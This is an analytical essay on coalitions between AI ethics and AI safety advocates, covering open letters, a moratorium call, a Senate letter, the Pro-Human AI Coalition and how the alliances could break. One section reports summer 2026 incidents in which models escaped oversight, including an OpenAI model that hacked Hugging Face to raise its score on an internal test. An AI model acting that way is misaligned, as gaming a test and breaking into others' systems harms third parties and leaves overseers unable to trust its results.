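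On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), made three main demands: that the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI, that independent auditors examine models, and that states remain free to go further than Congress. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause, which campaigns for fair elections.

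Less than two weeks later came a much more drastic demand, under the title Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The signatories want governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier AI, which they define as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. The full text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), published by a Nigerian press freedom group that signed it. The moratorium would end only when five conditions are met:

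- independent certification of models before release
- disclosure of safety spending, incidents and failed tests
- human rights and environmental duties, backed by civil and criminal liability
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

The signatories work on the ethics community's concerns, such as digital rights, labour and racial justice. Yet they also want to prohibit AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it, a risk that Good and Yudkowsky brought into the debate. Civil society groups at the UK's 2023 summit had urged governments to put well-established harms first, as the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* records.

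The Pro-Human AI Coalition is an organisation with more than 50 members. Its co-founders include Aguirre and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty, which also endorsed the declaration.

The table lists some signatories or members close to each community. The last column names prominent organisations missing from the lists of those behind the declaration and the Senate letter. A dash marks an unconfirmed entry.

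| Text or group | Main demands | Close to the ethics community | Close to the safety community | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Mary Robinson | Hinton; Bengio | – |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Human control; no concentration of power; liability for companies | AFL-CIO Tech Institute; Center for AI and Digital Policy; Whittaker | Future of Life Institute; PauseAI; ControlAI; Bengio | AI Now; DAIR; Algorithmic Justice League; Center for AI Safety; Americans for Responsible Innovation |
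| Senate letter, September 2026 | Binding standards; independent audits; no loss of strong state laws | Consumer Reports; Public Citizen; Demand Progress Action | Center for AI Safety Action Fund; FAR.AI; Secure AI Project | AI Now; DAIR; Electronic Frontier Foundation; PauseAI; ControlAI |
| Moratorium call, September 2026 | Halt frontier AI until five conditions are met | Media Rights Agenda and other free-expression groups | – | – |
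| Pro-Human AI Coalition | AI that is safe, fair and under democratic control | Center for AI and Digital Policy; Omidyar Network | Future of Life Institute; Americans for Responsible Innovation; AI Safety Asia | – |

An organisation missing from a list has not necessarily refused to sign. Americans for Responsible Innovation is not among the declaration's 42 organisations, but it belongs to the coalition that shares the "pro-human" name. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did not sign the Senate letter as an organisation, but its head, Malo Bourgon, signed as an individual. Perhaps nobody asked AI Now or DAIR to sign.

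Still, the safety groups' partners on the declaration and the Senate letter are mostly unions, consumer groups, parents' groups and religious organisations. Neither list of organisations includes the research institutes that led the criticism in 2023. The lists therefore show an alliance between the safety community and a wider public, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it has reconciled with its academic critics.

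### Where the agreements could break

The superintelligence statement is vague in the way Stix and Maas warned about. The signatories did not explain who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough. The statement calls for a "prohibition", but Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. This vagueness probably helped attract 800 signatures. A legislator who turned the statement into a bill would have to choose one reading and would lose the support of some signatories.

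The term "red lines" is also ambiguous, and people could campaign for them together for years before discovering that they want to ban different things. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* describes a meeting where participants wanted to derive red lines from human rights law, so that the lines would cover any use of AI incompatible with human dignity. Police use of face recognition could cross such a line without posing any risk of a catastrophe.

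The moratorium call is more precise, so its supporters have more to disagree about. Two weeks earlier, the digital rights group Fight for the Future had also demanded urgent regulation of dangerous AI. But in the group's *Statement* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, wanted rules that deal with the harm "without undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players". A worldwide halt would stop open frontier models along with private ones, and certification before release might favour large companies, which can best afford it.

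Supporters of the same moratorium text might also end up lobbying against each other over when to lift it. Suppose independent assessors find that a company can reliably control its new model and shut it down. Someone who backed the moratorium only out of fear of losing control would then want to lift it. A labour or environmental group would want to keep it until the company had also addressed data workers' conditions and its data centres' water use.

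### Four letters with few shared signatories

The Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology industry, has examined how compatible such efforts are. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, by its director, Pielemeier (2026), compares four open letters from the second half of 2026.

| Letter | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier, July | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | Tools for slowing automated AI development |
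| Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators, September | More than 200 academics, auditors and civil society representatives | Conditions for credible outside evaluation |
| Trust Needs Evidence, October | 141 academics, officials, company staff and civil society leaders | Principles for independent evaluation |
| Centering Human Rights in AI Governance, October | 84 academics, experts and organisations, mostly from outside the rich countries | Human rights and wider participation |

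All four letters were at least partly a response to how fast AI is advancing, and all their signatories wanted independent oversight. The signatories of three also asked for shared standards. Company employees and human rights groups therefore agree on independent oversight, which a legislature could write into law and which is close to the independent audits that both communities already supported.

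The two groups disagree about why rapid AI development is dangerous. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees warned that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing down. The human rights letter's signatories worried that rapid development widens existing inequalities and outpaces regulators in some countries. A treaty between the United States and China might satisfy the employees but give the human rights signatories no say.

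Geography matters as much in these joint letters as the difference between ethics and safety. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* criticised another expert letter, signed mainly by people at American and European institutions. It argued that if new institutions start only in Washington and allied forums, everyone else will have to manage the consequences. In July 2026, two networks of groups from poorer countries used the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* to call for an approach led by the global South. They also wanted it to respect "intergenerational justice", expressing concern for future people without mentioning superintelligence.

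Pielemeier found that few people had signed more than one of the four letters and that the organisers had worked separately at about the same time. He concluded that the field badly lacks coordination. The small overlap is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because only employees of frontier companies could sign the July letter, which excluded nearly everyone who signed the human rights letter. His own organisation also helps run the project that wrote the human rights letter. Still, the organisers did not plan the letters together, which resembles the compartmentalised coexistence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in some research papers.

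### The incidents of summer 2026 as a political shock

The signatories of the Senate letter based their case on recent events, citing a summer "wave of multi-agent AI incidents", whistleblower reports, and models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They named no company, but the best-known case that fits their description is the one Engagious used in its August tests. In that case, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to improve its score on an internal test, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

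The letter's signatories accused AI companies of breaking the public's trust and of hiding incidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models. Under the Advocacy Coalition Framework (ACF), these incidents would be an internal shock, which is usually followed by blame of this kind.

The superintelligence statement and the declaration came before that summer, so the incidents cannot have created the alliance, but they may have widened it. CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports that on 14 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to governments and AI developers about "unprecedented risks". On the same day, Greer said that unregulated AI threatens human rights "if not humanity itself". The moratorium call followed two weeks later, and the next day the Business and Human Rights Centre published the essay *A global moratorium is the only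 path to avoid AI apocalypse*. Many rights advocates would have called such language a distraction in 2023.

In between, however, the heads of leading AI companies called for a pause that September. The moratorium's signatories cited developers' acceptance of the need to slow down as "a significant admission" but did not mention the hacking. Rights groups may have changed their position because the industry changed its tone, although the incidents may also have helped to change that tone. Researchers could check whether groups that had never discussed loss of control began publishing about it between the hack and the executives' September statements. If they did, the incidents would be the better explanation.

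The shock also seems to have divided the companies. Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter on the same day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that rival laboratories' talk was full of "doom". Days earlier, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had supported a letter in favour of open weights. Supporters of binding rules could use this division, since divided opponents are easier to beat.

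So far they have not turned the opportunity into a federal law, which fits the theory that a shock is never enough by itself. Earlier incidents changed policy more easily when the remedy was small, as with the protests Stix and Maas mention against discriminatory algorithms in British visa decisions. A government can withdraw one program in a day, but the Senate letter's signatories want Congress to give an agency power over some of the richest companies in the world.

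### Arguments for and against broad alliances

Critics of broad alliances fear that partners will distort each other's demands. The Senate letter gives them some support, because it is mostly about catastrophic risk and never mentions discrimination, surveillance or workers. Consumer and democracy groups signed it anyway. In return, the safety groups promised to defend state laws, which include rules on biased insurance pricing and police face recognition. An ethics advocate might consider that a fair exchange, or might object that it protects existing laws without adding new ones.

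Safety advocates can also lose focus. Someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year may not want to spend that year campaigning for labels on chatbots. Leicht made a similar complaint about the safety groups' advertisements against the federal draft.

Some of the declaration's supporters are bound to split over other issues. The Institute for Family Studies promotes marriage, while UltraViolet, which endorsed the same declaration, campaigns for abortion rights. They can ignore that difference when discussing criminal liability for AI executives, but perhaps not when discussing what a chatbot should tell a pregnant teenager. Bannon's signature may be an even greater obstacle for the ethics community. Gebru and colleagues wanted migrants at automated borders to have a say in how governments use AI, and some people who share that aim will refuse to strengthen a man who campaigns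 for mass deportation. That would be a difference in deep core beliefs, which redrafting the declaration could not remove.

Defenders of alliances answer that groups with different aims often work together to pass laws. Stix and Maas argue that policymakers who see a divided community will treat it as a set of competing interest groups, and that the chance to shape AI policy will not last. Broad alliances also help when a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. A letter signed only by progressive groups gives a Republican senator little reason to support the bill, but a signature from the Institute for Family Studies might persuade one.

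I think the defenders are right about narrow measures and the critics about open-ended ones. Once a law requires independent audits, companies must comply even if the law's supporters later fall out. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, long after the campaign that helped produce it had ended. But supporters of a moratorium with five conditions would have to keep agreeing on whether each condition had been met. The more an agreement depends on later joint decisions, the more the partners need to know about each other's reasons before they sign.

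### What a signature is worth as evidence

Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* shows that the Nigerian group also signed the red lines call in 2025, a year before it joined the moratorium call. Signing both suggests a lasting concern about AI. But an organisation can sign a letter without ever speaking to the other signatories, so this does not show that the group planned anything with the safety researchers who also signed.

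Eight of the 20 organisations on the Senate letter had also endorsed the declaration, counting the Economic Security Project and its campaigning arm as one. Only two of the eight, the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI, are mainly safety groups. Whether eight is a large number depends on how many organisations might have signed, which nobody knows. If 200 were active on AI policy and each text attracted a random selection of them, about four (42 × 20 / 200) would appear on both lists. If only 100 were active, about eight would, so the real overlap would be no more than chance.

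Repeated, demanding work together is a better sign. Four groups sponsored one or both of California's bills on catastrophic risk in 2024 and 2025, and all four, or their national counterparts, signed the Senate letter in 2026. Two of the four are not mainly safety groups, so this small alliance has spanned both communities for more than two years.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition could become even stronger evidence of cooperation. It has its own chief executive and executive director, and one of its five lines of work is coordinating state, federal and international policy. Its steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute, Mila (the research institute Bengio founded) and Omidyar Network (one of the foundations behind Humanity AI). Funders from both sides of the dispute thus help run the same organisation, which counts against bradleclerc's view that the two sides have separate funders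 who reward hostility.

Shared staff and committees show that the coalition's members intend to cooperate, but most of the information about these arrangements comes from the coalition's own website. Stronger evidence would include grants from a safety funder to a group that works on discrimination, a lobbyist whom both communities pay, or identical amendments submitted by organisations from each. Researchers could also check whether the members agree on a negotiating position before they meet a senator, and whether they keep to it when the senator offers one of them a separate deal.
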